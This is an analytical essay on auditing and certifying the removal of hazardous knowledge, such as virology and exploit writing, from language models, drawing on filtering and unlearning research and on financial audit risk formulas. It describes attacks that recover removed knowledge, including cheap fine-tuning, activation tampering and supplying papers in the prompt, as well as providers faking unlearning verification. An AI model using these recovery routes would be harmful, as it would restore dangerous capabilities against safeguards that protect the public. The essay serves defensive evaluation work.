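Counting documents can mislead too, because an otherwise harmless document may contain one hazardous paragraph. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early language model that learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Their filter works on tokens, the words and word fragments a model processes, so it can remove a passage and leave the rest of the page.

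### Measuring the miss rate

An auditor can measure a filter's miss rate by seeding the data with known documents, much as drug makers test virus removal by spiking a liquid with virus. By the detection formula, a filter that misses 1% of documents like the seeds has only about a 5% chance of catching all of 300 seeds. If the filter catches all 300, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it misses less than about 1% of documents like them. In the example above, the filter would then miss at most about 100 of the 10,000 documents.

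Alternatively, the auditor could read a random sample of 3,000 documents the filter kept. If all 3,000 are clean, the same formula gives 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of the kept documents are hazardous. But 0.1% of 100 million is 100,000, ten times the number of hazardous documents before filtering. Even if the developer had never run the filter, a sample of 3,000 would be clean 74% of the time. To match the upper bound of 100 hazardous documents from the seed test, the auditor would have to read about 3 million documents.

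Seeds are much more efficient because the auditor supplies the hazardous documents instead of searching for them, but the results apply only to documents like the seeds. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless ones and tested their classifiers on those. The best classifier got an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged documents that are truly harmful, so this classifier could have missed up to about 8% of the harmful documents. When Chen and colleagues added it as a second step in filtering real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

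The auditor should take seeds from real texts that the developer has not used to build the filter. The seeds should vary in format and language, and the staff who run the pipeline should not know which documents they are. Splitting the seeds among more formats makes the result for each format less precise. If 300 seeds are split evenly among six formats, each format gets 50, and catching all 50 shows only that the miss rate for that format is below about 6%. The auditor must also keep a list of the seeds and, before training begins, remove any that the filter missed.

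Reading kept documents can still be useful if the auditor chooses them well. Documents with exactly one listed term, or with a score just below the classifier's threshold, are more likely to be misses than documents drawn at random. Choosing documents this way won't find a hazardous document that has no listed terms and scores well below the threshold.

### Unlearning and later training

When a developer uses unlearning after training, the auditor has no removed documents to inspect, and instead asks for the text that defined what the model should forget, the text that defined what it should keep, the settings, and copies of the weights from before and after unlearning. For example, when Rathi and Radford applied representation misdirection for comparison with their filters, they used medical papers as the text to forget and books from Project Gutenberg as the text to keep. The auditor can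 repeat the unlearning on the earlier weights and compare the results, which takes far less compute than repeating the original training.

The order of the steps matters too. O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, and found that further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid it. If a developer applies unlearning to a model in March and fine-tunes it for customers in April, the March records describe a version the developer no longer offers.

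Filtered models need the same attention, because knowledge can enter after the filter has run. O'Brien and colleagues handled this well in one experiment. Before training their models further on 98,764 multiple-choice questions, they ran the questions through the keyword list.

O'Brien and colleagues also had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with false information, hoping that a model trained on the results would learn the falsehoods. Instead, the training often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous topics. They suspect that text resembling biology papers helped the models guess without teaching them new facts. An auditor should still ask which model wrote any synthetic text, what source material it had, and whether the text went through the filter, even if the developer calls it safety data.

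Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, could reintroduce removed knowledge even if the new model's training data contains no hazardous documents. A teacher trained on unfiltered data may pass on knowledge that the filter was meant to exclude. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learned from two teachers, one trained for capability and one for safety. The safety teacher started from Beam's own pretrained weights, and an auditor would want to confirm which weights the capability teacher started from. Distillation can also help with removal, and Rathi and Radford cite evidence that a new model trained to imitate an unlearned one can match a model trained only on harmless data.

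### A checklist

Gomez and colleagues list records that an auditor of an AI company could request, including the origin of the training data, filtering logs and the history of changes to the code. The table adapts their list to knowledge removal and adds the checks discussed above.

| Stage | Records to request | Check the auditor can make |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Written scope, with dates and approvals | Label a sample of documents independently and compare |
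| Data intake | Origin and size of every source | Reconcile document counts from intake to training |
| Filtering | Keyword list, classifier, thresholds, logs of removals and replacements | Rerun the filter on part of the data and insert seeded documents |
| Training | Code history, configuration files, computing logs | Look for undocumented changes and jobs of the wrong size |
| Unlearning | Texts to forget and keep, settings, weights before and after | Repeat the step from the saved weights |
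| Later training | Fine-tuning data, synthetic data, teacher models | Trace each one back to a filtered source |
| Release | Hashes of the tested and released weights | Confirm that they match |

Some of this material is dangerous to handle, because the removed documents are a collection of the texts the developer wanted to keep away from people. For sensitive technical records, Gomez and colleagues suggest a clean room, where auditors work on a monitored system with no outside connection and cannot copy anything out.

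Auditors should also interview staff, who may remember that someone switched off the filter for a late batch of data. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose including interviews and access to training processes in audits of the most advanced developers. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors can rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Audits today are therefore much better at finding careless work than forged logs.

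### What developers disclose

Outsiders can do very little of this from published documents. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed statements by leading developers who had mentioned filtering for harmful content. None of the developers gave precise details of what they had filtered, how they had done it, how much they had removed, or how they had judged the result. OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its open-weight model that it had reused an existing filter to screen the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that such companies keep quiet about their training methods to protect a competitive advantage and because they worry about copyright.

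Chen and colleagues published a more informative account the same month. They name six kinds of classifier, explain how they tested them, and report the combination that failed. They do not give the share of data removed, and they describe experiments with a medium-sized model rather than the pipeline behind a product.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's late-2026 account of measuring and reducing the model's ability to write working exploits unusually frank, but notes that it appeared in a launch post rather than a technical report. He also infers that the model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in later training. If he is right,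 the removal left in place whatever the base model had already learned about hacking, and an auditor would also need the earlier model's records.

The Beam report describes safety filtering in one paragraph and gives no figures. The developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information, and left filters for specific harms to future work.

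## What tests on the finished model can show

A certifier who learns little from a developer's documents can still test the finished model. The obvious test is an exam on the removed subject. But a model can fail the exam when its knowledge has only been suppressed, so researchers have built harder tests that try to bring the knowledge out. O'Brien and colleagues ran a wide range of these tests on the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the same model could look safe in one test but not in another.

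### The range of tests

The table starts with the tests that look easiest to pass. Fine-tuning here means training a finished model further on a small amount of new text.

| Test | What goes in | What the tester measures | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | A question with four answers | Share correct, against 25% for guessing | The model does not pick the right answer when asked directly |
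| Answers scored without options | A question alone | Whether the right answer is the most probable one | The model does not favour the right answer even without options to compare |
| Prompts with examples | Solved questions, then a new one | Share correct | Examples do not bring the knowledge out |
| Attacks on activations | A question, plus a disturbance inside the network | Share correct | This disturbance does not get round the safeguard |
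| Unrelated fine-tuning | Harmless text, then questions | Change in score | The safeguard survives ordinary customisation |
| Fine-tuning on the subject | Removed material, then questions | Score as training goes on | This much training did not restore the knowledge |
| Information in the prompt | A question and a passage that answers it | Share correct | The model cannot use the knowledge even when someone supplies it |

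Passing a test shows only that the model withstood the attack the tester tried. O'Brien and colleagues warn that their attacks give a lower bound on the worst behaviour someone could get from their models, and that other attacks would probably be more effective.

The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Some had filtered training data, some had circuit breaking and some had both. The unfiltered model used for comparison was weak by commercial standards. The researchers trained it only until it could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions. Guessing gets a quarter right, so a safeguard could lower the score by only about 25 percentage points before it reached chance level.

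### Questions and prompts

The filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one on multiple-choice questions, but circuit breaking lowered scores further. The researchers had first dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868.

The order reversed when the test left out the answer options. In this version, the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, corrected for length, and checks whether the right answer has the highest. Across 1,076 questions, the filtered models did no better than chance, while models with circuit breaking scored slightly higher. A certifier who ran only the multiple-choice test would have preferred circuit breaking. The version without options is probably the better measure of knowledge, because a model given four answers together can sometimes rule out the implausible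 ones.

Solved examples can bring out knowledge that a plain question does not, because they show the model what kind of answer to give. With 16 examples in the prompt, the filtered models again scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than those with circuit breaking. In another attack, a program searches for a string of text that raises the model's score on any question. Filtering resisted that attack better than circuit breaking on average. Models with both safeguards also withstood the solved examples.

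To check that the models had not simply become worse at everything, the researchers gave them general exams, including 53 subjects outside biology and high school and college biology, and found only minor changes. They also point out that WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, whereas real biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as using tools or interpreting images.

A model can also pass every standard test of its output and still reveal a secret when given the right prompt. For *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026), researchers planted secrets in models and then ran the audits available to a practitioner. Each audit missed at least one kind of leak. One secret went undetected by every audit, yet a single prompt extracted it word for word. Every membership audit, a test of whether a given text was in the training data, flagged another secret that the researchers' attacks could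 not extract. For a certifier worried about weapons, missing an extractable secret is the worse error, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

### Tampering with the model

Besides writing prompts, someone who downloads a model's weights can alter its activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it processes a question. O'Brien and colleagues tuned one such alteration on 32 questions so that it would work on any question. The filtered models were surprisingly vulnerable to it in the multiple-choice test, but not when the researchers removed the options. The researchers suspect that the alteration helped the models pick likely options without giving them any knowledge of biology. If so, a test can mislead a certifier into thinking a model has knowledge it lacks, as well as into missing knowledge it has.

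Fine-tuning on unrelated text gives clearer evidence of suppression. Further training on Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. The articles could have taught the models little or nothing about the subject, so the models with circuit breaking must already have held the knowledge. Jain and colleagues (2023), whom O'Brien and colleagues quote, describe ordinary fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that stay in place. This test also matters for honest users, since a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could accidentally remove a safeguard.

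Fine-tuning on the removed subject is a harsher test. The researchers trained the models on two passes through the WMDP collection of hazardous papers, a total of about 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights). Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models stayed resistant for the whole run, more than ten times as long.

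A failure in this test is harder to interpret than a failure after training on Wikipedia, because the training text contains the subject. Any capable model will eventually learn virology from enough virology text, so the certifier has to look at how quickly the score rises. A tester could make the result clearer by training the model on some of the removed topics and testing it only on others. Quick improvement on those other topics would suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights.

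An attacker can also skip the training and paste the missing information into the prompt. To test this, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers, then asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking often still failed, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no defence worked when the researchers first fine-tuned a model on the subject and then supplied the abstract.

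A certifier shouldn't count success with the abstract as residual knowledge, because the knowledge came from the prompt. But such success does limit the certificate's value, especially for a model that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone with a search tool could read the same text without the model's help. That seems right for simple facts, but less so when the hard part is understanding and combining several papers. They also suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by offering a filtered model to everyone and giving only trusted users a library of the missing material.

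### How high a recovery cost counts as removal

Recovery cost includes the computing, data and money needed to restore removed knowledge by further training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for one of the *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning runs costs about $50, allowing close to 10 chip-hours at $5 each. The four runs took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours in all. The original wording could also mean that each run took 17 hours, in which case one run would cost $170, still a very small amount.

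The two papers disagree about whether the $50 attack was enough to undo the filter. O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as resisting the attack for all 10,000 steps, while Maiwald and colleagues describe the same 10,000 steps as the most it takes to recover the lost performance. The two groups may define recovery differently. In their own experiments on protein models, Maiwald and colleagues count performance as recovered once the filtered model matches the unfiltered one on a given measure. They tested only every few hundred steps, so they report each cost as a range. A certifier could also define recovery this way and report costs as ranges.

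A cost of $50 wouldn't stop anyone who was able to run the training. The run used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more.

They put more hope in the difficulty of getting the data. They suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to collect something similar to the WMDP datasets and questions, which cost over $200,000 to make. The $50 estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents they had filtered out, but they say nobody understands well how the effort spent on a dataset affects the strength of the attack. A cheap, crude collection might do nearly as well, so data is the least certain part of the recovery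 cost.

Comparing the model with a similar one that never saw the material would be a better test of removal than setting a fixed cost for restoring the knowledge. Computing gets cheaper, and a larger model costs more to fine-tune whether or not it holds the knowledge. If both models need about the same training to reach a given score, the removal has worked. Circuit breaking fails this standard, because the Wikipedia articles that restore the knowledge would not teach the subject to a model that had never learned it. A model trained on filtered data should come close to meeting the standard, apart from whatever it learned from documents the filter missed.

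Whether the model is safe to release is a separate question, which depends on the absolute cost of recovering the knowledge and on the attacker's alternatives, such as a downloadable model that its developer never filtered. A certifier could truthfully certify the removal and still have to warn a regulator that someone with the right documents and $50 might put the knowledge back. The recovery cost matters much less if the weights stay on the developer's servers, unless the developer lets customers fine-tune the model or someone steals the weights.

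The certificate should therefore describe the successful attack that used the least computing and data, including how much of each it used and the score it reached. Those amounts are only an upper limit on what recovering the knowledge requires, because someone may find an attack that needs less. If every attack failed, the certifier can report only which attacks it tried and how much computing and data it used on them.

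### Looking inside the model

An auditor can also look for traces of hidden knowledge in the model's activations, without trying to revive it. Goel and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations whether a text belonged to the set the model was supposed to forget. They used two standard benchmarks, one built from 200 invented author profiles and the other from BBC news articles and material about Harry Potter. The classifiers could still recognise the forgotten texts after all the major unlearning methods in the study.

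To measure how much remained, they compared activations from before and after unlearning. Let Y record whether a text was in the forgotten set, B be the original model's activations and U the unlearned model's. The information that each set of activations carries about Y, written I, has two parts:

I(Y; B) = information found only in B + shared information

I(Y; U) = information found only in U + shared information

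Unlearning erased the information found only in B and left the shared information. The score is only a lower bound on the shared information, so a high score is firm evidence that something remains, but a low score doesn't rule that out. Higher scores also correlated with greater vulnerability to attacks that reconstruct the forgotten text.

This method would need changes before a certifier could use it for hazardous knowledge. Its classifiers detect whether a text was in the forgotten set. If that set consists of virology papers, the classifiers could succeed just because the model responds to virology vocabulary, which wouldn't show that it could explain how to enhance a virus. The auditor could run the same classifiers on a model that never saw the papers to find out how much of the signal comes from vocabulary alone.

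Inspecting a model's internals also protects against a dishonest provider. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) showed with image classifiers that a provider could pass checks on a model's outputs in about 97% of trials without changing its internal representations. Their test runs the original and unlearned models side by side and measures four kinds of change in the activations. It checks whether the changes are larger for the forgotten images than for similar images the model should still know, and it requires at least two of the four measures to agree. On average it gave the right verdict about 95% to 99% of the time and rejected nearly all the deceptive submissions.

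A large internal change doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. Circuit breaking changes the activations but leaves the knowledge recoverable, so it might well pass a test like this one. Both methods also compare the model with an earlier version of itself. For an unlearned model, that earlier version contains the hazardous knowledge, so the auditor would have to handle it securely. A model trained on filtered data from the start has no earlier version to compare.

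### Statistical audits and their privacy cost

The definition of certified unlearning uses a number, ε, to limit how far an unlearned model may differ from one that never had the data. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, devised a way to show that the true ε is at least a certain size. They divide some of the training data into batches, train a model on a random half of those batches along with the rest of the data, and then have the model unlearn that half. The auditor examines the unlearned model and guesses which batches it had trained on, skipping any that are unclear. They repeat this several times. If the guesses are right more often than chance would explain, the unlearning left traces, and the higher the success rate, the larger ε must be.

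A simple case shows what the numbers mean. Suppose an observer has to decide whether a model came from unlearning or from retraining, and both are equally likely. When δ is zero, the best possible chance of being right is

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

With ε at 0.1, this is 52.5%, barely better than chance, but with ε at 5 it is 99.3%. Sarmasarkar and colleagues found very small lower bounds on ε for two methods with mathematical guarantees. For methods without guarantees, such as further training on the data the model may keep, the bounds often exceeded 50 or 60, and the definition rules out almost nothing at values that high.

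The audit can refute a claim of unlearning but can't confirm one, because a low bound may only mean that the auditor guessed badly. It also requires repeatedly training the model and running the unlearning method on it. The researchers did this with a collection of small images and the text of Shakespeare, but few developers could afford it for a large language model. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) similarly warns that if the detector in a membership audit cannot tell deleted records from records the model never saw, that shows only that this detector failed. A stronger attack might succeed.

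When the deleted data is personal, a successful audit creates a privacy risk. An auditor who can tell from a model's behaviour which records it once contained has learned who was in the data, and anyone else who can make the same comparison can learn it too. Tiwary and colleagues found this conflict in 2026. Their audit compares the original model with the unlearned one and looks for a gap between deleted and retained records. A wider gap is better proof of deletion, but it also risks exposing the people who asked for their records to be deleted. Tiwary and colleagues propose giving the auditor internal access while hiding the gap from ordinary users. However, according to *Deletion You Can Check*, an insider with copies of the model from before and after deletion, and a list of possible names, may still be able to work out whose records the developer deleted.

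The problem is much smaller for hazardous knowledge, since a virology paper contains no private information to protect. Still, an outsider with copies of the model from before and after unlearning could learn which subjects the developer tried to remove.

### Comparison with a reference model

Auditors who compare an unlearned model with a retrained one have to allow for ordinary differences between training runs. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) explains that two models trained on the same data can behave differently because of, for instance, different batch sizes. A standard statistical test looks for any difference, so even models that never saw the deleted data fail it. The framework, which Ribero developed with Antonin Schrab and Arthur Gretton, instead tests whether the unlearned model is closer to a retrained model or to the original.

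The safely retrained models passed this test. The only approximate unlearning method that passed was one that trains the model to attach random labels to the data it should forget. Fine-tuning, pruning and selective synaptic dampening all failed, although Ribero cautions that the team used simplified versions. Passing is a modest achievement, because a model can be closer to the retrained one and still retain much of what it should have forgotten. The test also requires a retrained model, and a developer that had one at full size could release it instead, so the test is more useful for trying out an unlearning method on small models.

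Moonshot published a simpler comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier reports that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during later training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and reward. It removed the security material from both stages but kept ordinary coding tasks. It then tested whether the model could write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, allowing three attempts at each. Constantin gives two other models' scores for comparison.

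| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have gained about 57 points over its predecessor. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or a sixth. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, because the share of tasks the model could not solve doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still has most of the ability, so a certifier could not call this removal. Moonshot aimed only to avoid advancing what freely available models can do, and it told the public how much ability remained.

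Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website confirms that K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so the cuts left K3's knowledge in place. That knowledge can't fully explain the released model's ability, though, because K3 solved only a third of the tasks. Most of the ability seems to have come from later training that the cuts didn't remove, including a great deal of ordinary programming.

Filtering may have worked so much better in *Deep Ignorance* because of the kind of knowledge it targeted. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge found in only a small part of the training data, such as facts about particular viruses. Writing exploits relies on much of the same knowledge as other programming work, so a developer can't filter it out of a model it wants to sell to programmers. A process auditor could have confirmed that Moonshot made every cut it described,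 and the model would still have solved four out of five tasks.

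## The audit risk model: trading reliance on the process against testing

A certifier who has audited a developer's pipeline will want to know how much testing the audit can replace. Financial auditors face the same question. They can't check every transaction, so they check a sample, and they accept a smaller one if they have reason to trust the company's bookkeeping. They have described this trade-off for more than forty years with a formula called the audit risk model.

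### The formula

An auditor checks whether a company's accounts contain a material misstatement, an error or fraud large enough to mislead people who rely on the accounts. *AS 1101*, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of public companies in the United States, defines the risks an auditor has to weigh. Inherent risk is the chance that a figure would be materially wrong if the company had no safeguards, or controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls, such as a manager's approval of every payment, neither prevent a material misstatement nor catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss it. The auditor can only estimate inherent risk and control risk, because they depend on the company, but can lower detection risk by testing more.

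An appendix to the sampling standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, multiplies the risks together:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The appendix splits detection risk into one factor for tests of individual items and another for the auditor's other tests, such as comparing this year's figures with last year's. The auditor chooses an acceptable audit risk, often 5%, estimates inherent and control risk, and solves for the rest:

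detection risk = audit risk / (inherent risk × control risk)

The better the controls, the higher the detection risk the auditor can accept and the smaller the sample.

Inherent risk depends on what could go wrong. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, compares a financial institution that holds billions of dollars in securities with a firm that makes two-ton concrete supports for expressways. If the institution left its certificates lying on tables, someone would soon steal them, but nobody would steal a concrete support. The risk of misstating the assets' value can be higher at the concrete firm, because anyone can look up a share price, while the supports contain special steel bought by the kilogram in a foreign currency. A certifier would also have to estimate inherent risk separately for each kind of knowledge, since a model trained on the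 open web will almost certainly learn ordinary programming but may never see a rare laboratory protocol.

| Term | In financial auditing | In knowledge removal |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | Chance of a material misstatement if the company had no controls | Chance that the model would hold the target knowledge if nobody tried to remove it |
| Control risk | Chance that the controls fail to prevent or catch the misstatement | Chance that the removal pipeline fails to remove the knowledge |
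| Detection risk | Chance that the auditor's tests miss a misstatement that is there | Chance that the spot-check misses residual knowledge that is there |
| Audit risk | Chance that the accounts are wrong and the auditor does not notice | Chance that the model holds the knowledge and passes anyway |
| Test of controls | Looking for a manager's approval on a sample of payments | Process audit |
| Substantive test | Asking customers to confirm what they owe | Spot-check |

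### Earning the right to rely on controls

Auditors use tests of controls to check whether a company's safeguards work, and substantive tests to check the figures themselves. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, an auditor who wants to rely on a control and do less substantive testing must first get evidence that the company designed the control well and that it worked throughout the period of reliance. Without that evidence, the auditor must set control risk at the maximum. The standard ranks the ways of testing a control by the strength of the evidence they usually give, from weakest to strongest: asking staff (which is never enough by itself), watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. The strongest test of a data filter would therefore be to rerun it.

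The auditor must also test the control directly. Under the same standard, an auditor can't infer from clean substantive tests that controls work, since the figures might have been right without them. A certifier therefore can't treat one clean spot-check as proof that the pipeline works, then use the lower control risk to justify the small size of that same spot-check.

Control tests can use small samples. AS 2315 gives the example of an auditor who can tolerate a control failing 5% of the time and finds no failures in a sample of 60. If the true failure rate were 5%, a sample of that size would contain no failures only about 4.6% of the time. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six large accounting firms and found that the firms' usual settings implied samples of 22 to 59 items.

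The firms also reported large differences in substantive testing. One firm accepts 30% confidence from a sample when inherent and control risk are low and its other tests are effective, but wants 95% when the risks are high and the other tests are ineffective. If a defect would show in 2% of items, the detection formula gives sample sizes of 18 for 30% confidence and 149 for 95%.

### A worked example

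Suppose a certifier will accept an audit risk of 5%. The model is large and was trained on web text, so the certifier sets inherent risk at 1. Any residual knowledge would show in 2% of probes, so n independent probes would all miss it with probability 0.98^n.

If the certifier does not rely on the pipeline, control risk is also 1. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (1 × 1), or 5%, and the certifier needs 149 probes. If an audit of the pipeline justifies a control risk of 20%, detection risk can rise to 0.05 / (1 × 0.2), or 25%, and the certifier needs only 69 probes, 80 fewer than without the audit.

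### What the product leaves out

The 5% in this example is the chance that a model both holds the knowledge and passes the test. Someone who reads a certificate already knows the model passed, and wants to know the chance that it holds the knowledge anyway.

If 1,000 models come from pipelines with a control risk of 20%, the knowledge survives in 200 of them, and a test with a detection risk of 25% misses 50 of those. The 800 models without the knowledge all pass, so 50 of the 850 passing models, or 5.9%, still hold it. That is close to the 5% target, but the two figures are far apart when control risk is 100%. All 1,000 models then hold the knowledge, and the stricter test, which requires more than twice as many questions, still passes 50 of them, so 100% of the certified models are defective.

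That happens because the certifier assumed from the start that the defect was certain, and no test result can overturn a certainty. Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the general formula. If q is inherent risk times control risk, or the chance of residual knowledge before testing, and d is detection risk, then

chance of residual knowledge after a clean test = qd / (qd + 1 − q)

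This assumes that a model without the knowledge always passes. The table applies both methods to the example, with a target of 5%.

| Chance of residual knowledge before testing | Probes, by multiplying the risks | Chance of residual knowledge if they are all clean | Probes needed to bring that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 5.3% | 37 |
| 20% | 69 | 5.9% | 78 |
| 50% | 114 | 9.1% | 146 |
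| 90% | 144 | 33% | 255 |
| 100% | 149 | 100% | No number is enough |

The correction adds only a few probes for a good pipeline. It matters most for a bad pipeline, where using the product makes the certifier much too confident.

### The published debate

Leslie made this criticism of the American formula in 1984. An early version left out inherent risk, in effect setting it at 1, and a later standard added it as a factor. Leslie argued that this could make matters worse, because multiplying by inherent risk gives too much credit when the risk is low and doesn't account for the danger when it is high. In one of his cases, the chance of a misstatement before the audit is 75%. The formula's product is 2.25%, but the chance that the accounts are wrong after a clean audit is 8.3%. To reduce that chance to 3%, an auditor would need a sample more than twice as large as the product implies. A study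 group of the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants had already recommended the Bayesian version.

Leslie reports that Cushing and Loebbecke criticised the formula in 1983 for multiplying risks that may not be independent, and suggested that auditors consider the quality of the controls when estimating inherent risk. A certifier has the same problem if one mistake can cause both the pipeline and the spot-check to fail.

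Leslie's own answer was to separate preventive controls, which stop errors from arising, from detective controls, which catch them afterwards. Only preventive controls lower the chance of an error before testing. Filtering is preventive, and unlearning can count as preventive if it removes the knowledge. A developer's own exam of the finished model is detective. Suppose a developer trains a model on unfiltered text, makes no attempt at removal, and reports that its exam found no virology knowledge. If the model was certain to learn virology, the exam missed it, and so did any later spot-check that found nothing. A certifier who set control risk at 20% because of that exam would still face a 100% chance of residual knowledge.

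Leslie also thought the simple Bayesian formula too crude, because it treats accounts as either perfectly correct or wrong by exactly the amount that matters, while real errors come in every size. When he divided the starting probability equally between errors just below and just above the limit, a clean sample left the chance of a material error at almost 50%, because a sample of that size could not distinguish the two. The worked example has the same problem, because it assumes that residual knowledge would show in 2% of probes. If it showed in only 0.5%, 69 probes would miss it 71% of the time. With control risk at 20%, the chance that a certified model held the knowledge would then be 15% instead of 5.9%.

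The profession replies that the formula guides judgement and does not replace it. AS 2315 describes the model as "not intended to be a mathematical formula including all factors" that may affect the risks, and adds that some auditors find it useful for planning. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) similarly warns in its guide *Audit Sampling* (1992) that the result is only a general indication of an acceptable risk. Leslie anticipated this defence and answered that auditors should plan with a model consistent with the one they later use to evaluate the evidence, because their opinion concerns whether the accounts are actually wrong.

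The defence works better for accountants than it would for a certifier of models. The early American standard described setting inherent risk at 1 as conservative, because experience showed that the true figure was substantially lower. If most accounts would be roughly right without controls, a clean audit usually means that they are right. For a large model trained on unfiltered web text, an inherent risk near 1 may be accurate, and the product of the risks is most misleading when inherent risk is that high.

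AS 2301 also requires auditors to set control risk at the maximum in two different situations, when controls are missing or ineffective and when there is too little evidence to justify anything lower. Both enter the product as the same value, but a Bayesian certifier has to separate them. If a developer did nothing to remove the knowledge, q should be close to 1, and a clean result should make the certifier doubt the test. If a developer ran a pipeline that nobody has audited, q is unknown, and a certifier might start at 50%. The same 149 probes would then bring the chance of residual knowledge just below 5%. A certificate that quotes a probability should use the Bayesian figure and state the value of q used to calculate it.

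### Where a control-risk figure could come from

Financial auditors mostly set control risk by judgement. The AICPA guide gives rough bands for it, which the table converts into numbers of probes using the product formula and the figures from the worked example.

| Auditor's judgement of the controls | Control risk | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial reliance is justified | 10–30% | 35–89 |
| Moderate reliance is justified | 20–70% | 69–131 |
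| Little or no reliance is justified | 60–100% | 123–149 |

Two certifiers could agree that a pipeline deserves substantial reliance and still ask for very different numbers of probes. Commercial pressure may also influence how many they ask for. Leslie reports that some members of an AICPA task force worried that auditors competing for clients would assess inherent risk as low to reduce their work. A certifier paid by developers could assess control risk as low for the same reason.

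Control risk is the chance that the model learned the forbidden subject from hazardous documents the filter missed. The filter's miss rate measures only the share of those documents that got through, so it isn't enough to set control risk. To connect the two, a developer could train a series of small models, each with a different known number of hazardous documents left in its data, and see how many it takes before a model can answer questions on the subject. Rathi and Radford did something similar when they added errors to their filter's labels. The certifier would still have to judge whether a larger model needs fewer documents.

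A certifier could estimate control risk more directly from a track record, by thoroughly testing earlier models from the same pipeline and measuring the share that held the knowledge. To show with 95% confidence that the pipeline fails less than 20% of the time, the certifier would need 14 models in a row without a failure, because 0.8^14 is about 4.4%. Few developers will have trained 14 large models with an unchanged pipeline. A certifier willing to assume at the start that every failure rate is equally likely could use a looser rule, under which the chance that the next model fails is 1/(n + 2) after n successes and no failures. Three successes would then justify a figure of 20%, though that figure depends heavily on the starting assumption.

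Clean test results are better evidence about a removal pipeline than about a company's financial controls, provided that the tests were hard enough to bring out suppressed knowledge. The PCAOB doesn't count clean results as evidence about controls, and accounts are often correct without any. But a model trained on web text would rarely lack common knowledge unless something had removed it. Clean results still shouldn't replace the process audit, because only an audit can show that the developer ran the same pipeline on the new model.

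Control risk also depends on what knowledge is being removed. Moonshot's cuts left K3.1 Pro with most of its hacking ability, so anyone certifying removal by that method should set control risk near 1. The *Deep Ignorance* filters might justify a lower figure for facts about viruses.

### Why some testing should remain

Taken literally, the formula can eliminate testing. If a certifier sets inherent risk at 1 and both control risk and acceptable audit risk at 5%, detection risk can be 100%, so the certifier needs no probes. A table in AS 2315 includes some combinations of good controls and other effective tests that make a further sample unnecessary.

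AS 2301 requires some substantive testing of each relevant claim about every significant account, regardless of control risk. The standard explains that internal controls have inherent limitations, and that accounts which managers could manipulate by overriding the controls usually need more substantive evidence. A removal pipeline has the same weakness, because the staff who run the filter can usually switch it off. Drug regulators let manufacturers skip the sterility test for some heat-sterilized products, but only where the manufacturer can calculate how many microbes survive the heat.

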